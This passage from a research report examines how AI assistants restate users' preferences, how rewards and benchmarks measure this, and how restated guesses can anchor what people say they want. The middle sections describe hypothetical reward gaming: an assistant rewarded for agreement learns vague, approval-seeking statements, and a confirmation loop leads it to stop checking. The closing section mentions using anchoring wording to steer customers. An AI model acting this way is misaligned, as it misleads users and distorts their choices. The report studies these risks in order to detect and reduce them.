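Of the 30 participants, 29 agreed that the rules accurately described their preferences. This is limited support for restating preferences, because the researchers scored accuracy against a fixed preference profile and didn't test whether the rules predicted choices that participants would have made for themselves. In the film experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues, people approved of summaries that didn't predict their choices any better, so the participants' agreement may not mean that the rules were predictive.

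In one of the paper's examples, a user says to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, but the rule is written as "after lunch". For someone who eats at noon, that would wrongly rule out coffee between noon and 2 pm. Reading the rule back would give the user a chance to correct it, and users are fairly likely to notice this kind of mistake because they stated the preference only minutes earlier.

### Rewarding a good restatement

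Most of this work trains assistants to ask questions, not to restate what they think the user wants. CollabLLM comes closest to training restatement, because its reward applies to any kind of reply. In one example, the assistant checks a guess with the user by asking whether the conclusion should keep the introduction's engaging tone. But Wu and colleagues didn't separate such guesses from open questions, so their results can't show which helped.

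The same approach could train restatements if the reward depended on what the assistant believes after the user has replied. With the cost-benefit rule used for the Lisbon hotel, the reward could be

−(chance that the assistant's preference is wrong after the reply) × L − c,

where L is the number of minutes that a wrong preference costs the user and c is the time the check takes. A wrong guess that the user corrects then earns as much as a right guess that the user accepts, apart from the extra time the correction takes.

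A simpler reward, given whenever the user agrees, would teach the assistant to be vague. Suppose 60 of 100 travellers to Lisbon care most about price and 40 about location, and the assistant has no other information. It could say "You'd take a cheap room even if it's half an hour out." The 60 would agree, and of the other 40, 20 would notice the mistake and correct it and 20 would go along with it. If it instead said "You want good value in a convenient place," all 100 would agree, and the assistant would learn nothing and book a cheap room for everyone. As before, a wrong booking wastes 30 minutes, reading a restatement takes 15 seconds, and an open question takes 2 minutes but uncovers 95% of the errors.

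| What the assistant does | Users who agree | Assistant has the right preference | Average minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the vague statement | 100% | 60% | 12.25 |
| Makes the specific statement | 80% | 80% | 6.25 |
| Asks an open question | n/a | 98% | 2.60 |
| Acts silently | n/a | 60% | 12.00 |

Rewarding the assistant for agreement favours the vague statement, which is the worst of the four options for users, slightly worse than silence because they have to read it. Rewarding it for accuracy after the user replies favours the open question here, but would favour the specific statement if the assistant's first guess were right more often.

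The reward needs a standard of accuracy that the assistant can't influence. For a simulated user, this is the list of preferences assigned before the conversation. For a real person, it could be a held-out choice they make later, without seeing a restatement.

Simulated users also need to make the mistakes people make, including missing some of the assistant's wrong guesses. If they caught nearly every one by checking it against their list, the assistant would learn that restating is almost always safe.

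### Learning from real corrections

Real conversations contain corrections that no one had to simulate. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message to judge each word of the previous reply. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The researchers then show the same model the complaint and calculate how likely it would have been to write each word had it known. For each word (strictly, each token), the training signal is

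log(probability with the user's next message ÷ probability without it).

The signal is negative for the unwanted words after "YES", so training makes them less likely. If the user changes the subject, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model learns almost nothing.

The researchers trained several small models on 14,000 real conversations, most of which contained signs of dissatisfaction or requests for changes. Qwen3-8B's score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its win rate on a general helpfulness test rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on the same number of randomly chosen conversations produced gains about half as large and slightly lowered performance on harder mathematics and programming questions.

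Kleine Buening and colleagues tested learning an individual's preferences only with simulated users. A model adapting to someone who liked short, casual answers beat its original version over 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and it adapted again when the user's preference reversed. A real traveller who replied "No, location matters more this time" would give a similarly clear signal. But because the method takes replies at face value, a user who absent-mindedly says "Yes, that's right" to a wrong guess would presumably make the assistant more likely to repeat it. The researchers also warn that the method doesn't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

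*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) shows that a model can get worse when it keeps learning from misleading user reactions. Small models shopped for users each simulated day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge marked as successful. When the judge had access to the true result, the average score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work and could see the user's comments, its score peaked at about 52 in the first week of a year-long test and fell to 5 by the end.

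Kongsilp then used a separate model to judge the users' reactions. One version gave full marks when a user said "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left without buying anything. Three of its five runs collapsed after learning from one to three such goodbyes on the first night. The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misclassified only 1.0% of polite complaints and goodbyes as successes, down from 15.8%, and four of its five runs stayed close to the best possible score for two weeks. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of the examples they learned from were real successes. They had found only about two usable examples a day, compared with about 20 when the judge had access to the results. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this shortage caused the decline.

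Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the training examples correlated at −0.81 with the final score. This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures. The first night is a fairer test, because all the runs began at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that learned from users' reactions, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less.

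In a customer-service test, the judge read people's reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights. The agent failed to do it, but the customer couldn't see the booking database and thanked the agent warmly. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days. It still fell to 13% when the judge had the true results, so mistaken thanks can't explain the whole decline.

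These were very small models with simulated users, and in the shopping test they mostly learned how to complete a purchase. Larger models may be less fragile. But a traveller who confirms "You care most about price" is in a similar position to that customer, because they haven't seen the hotel. Their later choices, such as cancelling the room or booking a central one next time, would be better evidence of what they want. Kongsilp likewise suggests learning from what users do, because people don't buy things just to be polite.

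### When wrong confirmations become training data

Companies often train assistants with a reward model, which learns to score replies from people's choices between them. Wenbin Wu's *Aligning to Illusions*, the paper in which people rarely noticed that their choices had been swapped, also tests how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu took about 160,000 pairs of replies, each labeled with the one people had preferred, and reversed a random share of the labels before training. He tested two models on pairs whose labels he had not changed.

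The reward signal, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies, halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and when 32.6% were wrong for the larger one. The standard measure, how often the model scores the preferred reply higher, changed little, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were wrong.

The halving may be less serious than it sounds, because a model trained on unreliable labels should give less extreme scores and can still rank most replies correctly. Wu therefore also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 replies. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and it disappeared at 50%, when the labels contained no information. Yet the reward models' scores for the chosen replies kept rising as the number of replies to choose from increased, so a developer who watched only those scores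 would have seen steady improvement.

Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest differences left the signal largely intact, but reversing them on the 30% with the smallest differences nearly eliminated it.

Those results suggest that anchored confirmations could be harmful as training data, though no one has tested this and the rest of the argument is inference. Suppose an assistant guesses that price comes first, and some users who have no firm view agree. If the developer treats their answers as true preferences, the next version of the assistant becomes more confident in the guess and makes it more often, which produces more agreement. The errors would be concentrated among people with weak preferences, whose choices are the kind of close calls that did the most damage in Wu's experiment. Unlike Wu's random errors, they would also all favour the assistant's own guess,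 so collecting more data wouldn't average them out. If the developer tested the new version on confirmations collected in the same way, its accuracy would appear to improve.

The loop could also lead the assistant to stop checking. Suppose its guess is right for 90% of travellers, and the other 10% notice the mistake only 13.6% of the time, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. The log would then show 98.6% agreement. In the Lisbon example, an assistant that treated this figure as its true accuracy and assumed that users catch half of its mistakes would stop checking once it was 98.3% sure. It would book cheap rooms for everyone without asking, and the 10% of travellers who wanted something else would no longer get a chance to say so.

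Training only on corrections wouldn't solve this, because the assistant would learn mainly from users who noticed its mistakes and too little from those it guessed right about. A developer could instead record whether each stated preference came before or after the assistant's guess, and give less weight to those that came after.

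## Benchmarks and a test that would detect anchoring

Developers often test how an assistant deals with users on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored automatically. *PrefIx*, from February 2026, scores how well an agent adapts to the way a person likes to work. It covers 14 aspects of an interaction, with 31 possible settings in total. One aspect is confirmation, which a user may want before every action, once for a group of related actions, or not at all. Each simulated user has one setting and must show it without stating it, for example by getting impatient when the agent stops to ask.

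Four agents attempted 283 tasks with and without a record of an earlier conversation in which the user's reactions hinted at their preferences. With the record, the agents' average score for fitting the user's preferences rose from 3.28 to 3.88 out of 5, a gain of 18.5%, and their scores for the user's experience rose by 7.6%. Agents given the record also had instructions to look for preferences in it, which may explain some of the gain. Language models gave the scores, which agreed moderately to well with those of five volunteers on a sample of 20 conversations.

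A high score on confirmation means that the agent asks as often as the user likes, but the user may not read the questions. Most of Anthropic's professional testers approved a dangerous command, and they might have been happy with the number of requests.

### Four months with the same user

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, introduced MemPABench, which tests whether an assistant can learn such preferences over months of use. Most of its four simulated users' preferences are based on characters in *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. Each user works with the assistant through 99 sessions over four simulated months. Each has 14 preferences about the assistant's behaviour, such as how much detail it gives and when it acts without asking, and these can differ between work and private life. Five times per user, the consequences of something the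 assistant does lead the user to change a preference.

The table shows how often assistants then chose the right setting, averaged over four language models. Random choices would be right 45.2% of the time.

| Memory | Right setting | Right both at work and in private, where the two differ | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Three retrieval-based systems | about 50% | 20–22% | 11–15% |
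| A file of notes | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Told the right setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Retrieval-based memory searches stored messages or notes for passages that resemble the user's latest message. It did no better than no memory, apparently because the passages it found were mostly about earlier tasks and rarely about how the user liked the assistant to behave. The search found a relevant preference in only seven of 334 sampled tests. The file of notes, which the assistant reads in full, contained a relevant preference in 60 of 111 tests.

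The file helped overall, but assistants applied its contents in the wrong settings. One user asked in a private session to take one task at a time. The assistant recorded this as a general rule and usually followed it at work too, where the user wanted something else. OpenAI's revised Model Spec warns against this mistake. A restatement that included the setting, such as "You like one task at a time at home. Is it the same at work?", would let the user correct the mistake, but MemPABench doesn't test this.

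For the five hardest settings, even assistants that had been told the right preference and selected it followed it well only 60% of the time. For example, one assistant chose to hide its reasoning and then gave three reasons for its answer. A user could therefore correct a guess, see the assistant accept the correction, and still get the old behaviour.

The results come from only four invented users, and the researchers chose the settings themselves where the television scripts gave no evidence. The model that played the users also rated how well the assistant had met their preferences, so we can't infer from those ratings how real people would feel.

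### Users who start without settled preferences

The users in both benchmarks always know what they want. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, dropped this assumption in CoShop, a shopping benchmark. Its simulated users start with preferences about two to four features of a product, on average, out of several dozen that will matter to them. They form the others only if the agent helps in the right way:

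- A question is enough for features such as price or size.
- An example is necessary for features that people recognise when they see them, such as whether a film builds up slowly.
- An explanation is necessary for technical features, such as the difference between two fabrics.

The agent has up to five turns of conversation, then searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one using only the preferences they have formed by then, and the agent and user succeed if it is the hidden target. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the best result, 56% on clothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 27.6% across clothing, films and books, compared with 94.3% when it had every preference from the start. Newer models may do better.

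No agent helped users form more than 54% of their preferences on average. The agents asked questions and showed examples, but didn't volunteer explanations of technical features. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things users had already said clearly, which takes up users' time and gives the agent little new information.

Saracay and colleagues also asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater. Everyone needed an example or an explanation for at least one of ten features. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after an example and 75% after an explanation. Open questions are weak here because a traveller who doesn't know that rooms facing the courtyard are quieter won't ask for one. But the researchers counted any preference people wrote down, so the study can't show whether the examples revealed what people wanted or suggested it to them.

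CoShop can't show this either, because the target item determines every preference in advance. The agent can affect when a user discovers they want wool, but it can't make them want cotton instead. Preferences also never change once formed. *AcCoRD* has the same limitation, even for preferences that its simulated users are supposed to discover during the conversation.

### What the usual scores miss

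Suppose a travel company tries two assistants on similar groups of customers. One tells everyone that they care most about price, the other that they care most about location, and 80% of each group agree. At least 60% of customers would then have agreed with whichever statement they read, because the two agreement rates add up to 160%.

The anchoring shows up only when the company compares the two groups, not in either assistant's own results. Both assistants have an agreement rate of 80%. Both also book hotels that fit the preferences their customers confirmed, so they do well on any measure of task success that uses those preferences as the standard. Customers may also be satisfied, since they got what they said they wanted and never saw the alternative.

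A standard of success that doesn't depend on the user's replies would help, but such standards can be unreliable. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people replace the simulated user in 165 customer-service tasks. People rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic test as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Even these participants were playing customers with written goals, so they had no preferences of their own for an assistant to influence.

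Simulated users with fixed preferences can't show anchoring, because they can check any guess against their list of preferences. Hyk and Saisubramanian told their simulated user that its written profile was its "COMPLETE set of preferences" and forbade it to invent others. When the profile doesn't cover something, it has to say it doesn't mind. A real person might form a preference on the spot, perhaps the one the assistant has just suggested.

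Giving the simulated user more freedom would mostly reveal how suggestible the underlying model is. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tested language models for anchoring in 2,430 set-ups, varying choices including the model, its instructions and the treatment of outliers, and showed how such choices can lead researchers to different conclusions. The choice of model also affects results on ordinary benchmarks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

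Existing checks on simulated users might not catch this problem. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as giving them the wrong goal or having them approve broken work. Three earlier sets of checks each detected only five or six of the faults, and their combined scores favoured simulated users who approved broken work. A new set detected all ten. But none of the faults concerned how a user responds to a guess about their preferences, so a simulated user could pass every check and still be impossible to anchor.

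### A proposed experiment

Measuring anchoring requires real people with their own preferences. The following experiment is this report's proposal, and nobody has run it. The nearest existing design is that of Wojtowicz and colleagues, who used random assignment and held-out choices but no altered guesses or later retest. The experiment could use hotels:

1. Participants choose between 20 pairs of hotels for a trip they would like to take. The assistant learns from 12 of the choices, and the researchers hold out the other eight.
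2. Participants rate how much five features of a hotel matter to them, from 1 to 5. The researchers pick these at random from a list of ten, so that the other five remain unrated.
3. The assistant estimates a rating for all ten features.
4. The researchers randomly assign each participant to one of four groups. One gets no check. Another gets an open question about each feature, such as "How much does price matter to you on this trip?" A third sees the assistant's real guess and can accept or change it. The last sees a plausible alternative in the same words.
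5. Everyone makes eight new choices with no guess in view.
6. A week later, everyone rates all ten features and makes another eight choices, again with no guess in view.

A few participants, picked by lottery, could win a stay at a hotel they chose, which would give everyone a reason to choose carefully.

The early ratings show what people thought before anyone suggested an answer. Asking them to recall their views afterwards would be less reliable, because *What have I just done?* found that anchors also influence people's judgements of their own recent behaviour. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) recorded pathologists' own estimates before showing them an AI system's advice. On average, the pathologists moved about halfway towards the advice, and they moved towards it both when it would have improved their estimates and when it would have made them worse.

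Participants rate only half of the features at first because rating a feature may help people settle on a preference. If the guess has less influence on the features they rated first, asking an open question before guessing would be an easy way for assistants to reduce anchoring.

The alternative guess has to be believable, or nearly everyone will reject it. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) collected estimates from people who had seen no anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles as anchors for other people. A pilot could find similar values for each hotel feature, perhaps 2 and 4. Someone with a real guess of 2 would then see 4 as the alternative, and someone with a real guess of 4 would see 2. The test needs both directions because high anchors had more influence than low ones in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*.

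The held-out choices, which participants made before the check, show whether the assistant ended up with a better description of what they originally wanted, and their later choices show whether the guess influenced them. If people who read that price matters little to them still pick more expensive hotels a week later, the guess had a lasting effect.

To separate anchoring from learning, the researchers could base the assistant's guess on three choices for some participants and 12 for others, and tell each participant the number. Participants who are learning from the guess should give it more weight when it is based on 12 choices.

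### What to measure

The first two measures use only features that participants rated before seeing a guess.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Of the guesses at least two points from the earlier rating, the share that participants change to within one point of it |
| Correct preferences wrongly changed | Of the guesses that match the earlier rating, the share that participants change by at least two points, if the new rating predicts their held-out choices less well |
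| Time spent | Minutes from the start of the check to the final answer, plus any time spent fixing mistakes later |
| Anchoring index | The difference between the mean answers of people who saw two different guesses, divided by the difference between the guesses |

The second measure needs a correction, because some people change their rating the second time regardless of what they see. Suppose 8% of people in the open-question group make a harmful change, compared with 11% of those who saw a correct guess. The restatement would then account for about 3 of those 11 percentage points. In the Lisbon example, an effect of that size meant that restating was never the best option.

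For the anchoring index, take participants for whom the assistant's real guess about the importance of price is 2. At random, some see that guess and others see 4. The first group gives a mean answer of 2.8 and the second a mean answer of 3.4, so the index is

(3.4 − 2.8) ÷ (4 − 2) = 0.3.

An index of 0 means that the guess made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the answers differed by as much as the guesses did. In the television experiment, predictions of 1.5 and 4.5 stars shown before the episode produced an index of 0.23, or 0.08 when the researchers described the prediction as tentative. The assistant's real guess must be the same for both groups. Otherwise, people who saw 4 might give higher answers because price mattered more to them.

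*An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers’ Price Judgment* uses medians. Means work better on a five-point scale, where the median can stay at 3 even when many people change their answers.

The index doesn't show which guess had more influence. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* uses a one-sided version that compares each group with people who saw no anchor. If similar participants in the open-question group averaged 2.9, the real guess moved answers by 0.1, or 11% of the possible 0.9. The alternative moved them by 0.5, or 45% of the possible 1.1. An assistant with these results would do little harm when its guess was good and much more when it was bad. The one-sided version becomes unstable when the guess is very close to the open-question answer, because it then divides by almost zero.

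Anchoring of this size would be fairly easy to detect. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, about 55 people in each group would give an 80% chance of finding a difference of 0.6 points. Spoiled guesses are much harder to measure. Distinguishing 11% from 8% with the same reliability would take about 1,500 correct guesses in each group, or several hundred people per group even if each contributes four or five.

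These results would give the detection rate, the time required and the share of spoiled guesses for the cost-benefit rule. Developers could also use them to make simulated users more realistic.

### Showing people altered guesses

The experiment would deceive some participants by presenting an altered guess as the assistant's own. An ethics board classed the study by Wojtowicz and colleagues as an exempt behavioural intervention, but altered guesses need a stronger justification and closer review. Altered guesses about hotels are easier to defend than those about health, politics or relationships, where a false suggestion about what someone wants could do lasting harm.

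Researchers can tell participants at the start that some guesses may be wrong and that they will learn the full purpose of the study at the end. This might make people more careful than they would be at home. In the price-judgement experiment, some people in each group received an explicit warning about anchoring and others didn't. The same comparison here would show how much the warning matters.

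Researchers could also avoid the deception by having the assistant make two guesses, each from six of the participant's choices, and showing one at random whenever the two differ. A statement such as "Going by six of your choices, price doesn't matter much to you" would then be an honest report of what the assistant concluded. However, fewer guesses would be clearly wrong, so the detection rate would be less precise. I expect the two guesses to differ mostly for people with weak preferences, who are also most at risk of anchoring.

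If the researchers do use altered guesses, they can't reveal them until after the retest, so some participants will spend a week with a false idea of what they want. The study should therefore run separately from participants' own assistants, which could save an altered guess to memory and let it affect real bookings. At the debriefing, the researchers should show each person which guesses were altered, next to the person's earlier ratings, and offer to delete that person's data. Anyone who won a hotel stay should be able to choose again.

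Debriefing may not fully undo the effect. *Aligning to Illusions* cites earlier experiments in which manipulated choices influenced later ones. Participants could rate the features again after the debriefing, so the researchers can see whether any influence remains and discuss it with those affected.

*PrefIx* warns that developers could tune an agent's interactions to manipulate users into compliance. Similarly, a company that wanted to steer its customers could use the anchoring index to find the most persuasive wording. Publishing the index for assistants already in use, along with the wording tested, would help outsiders spot such manipulation.
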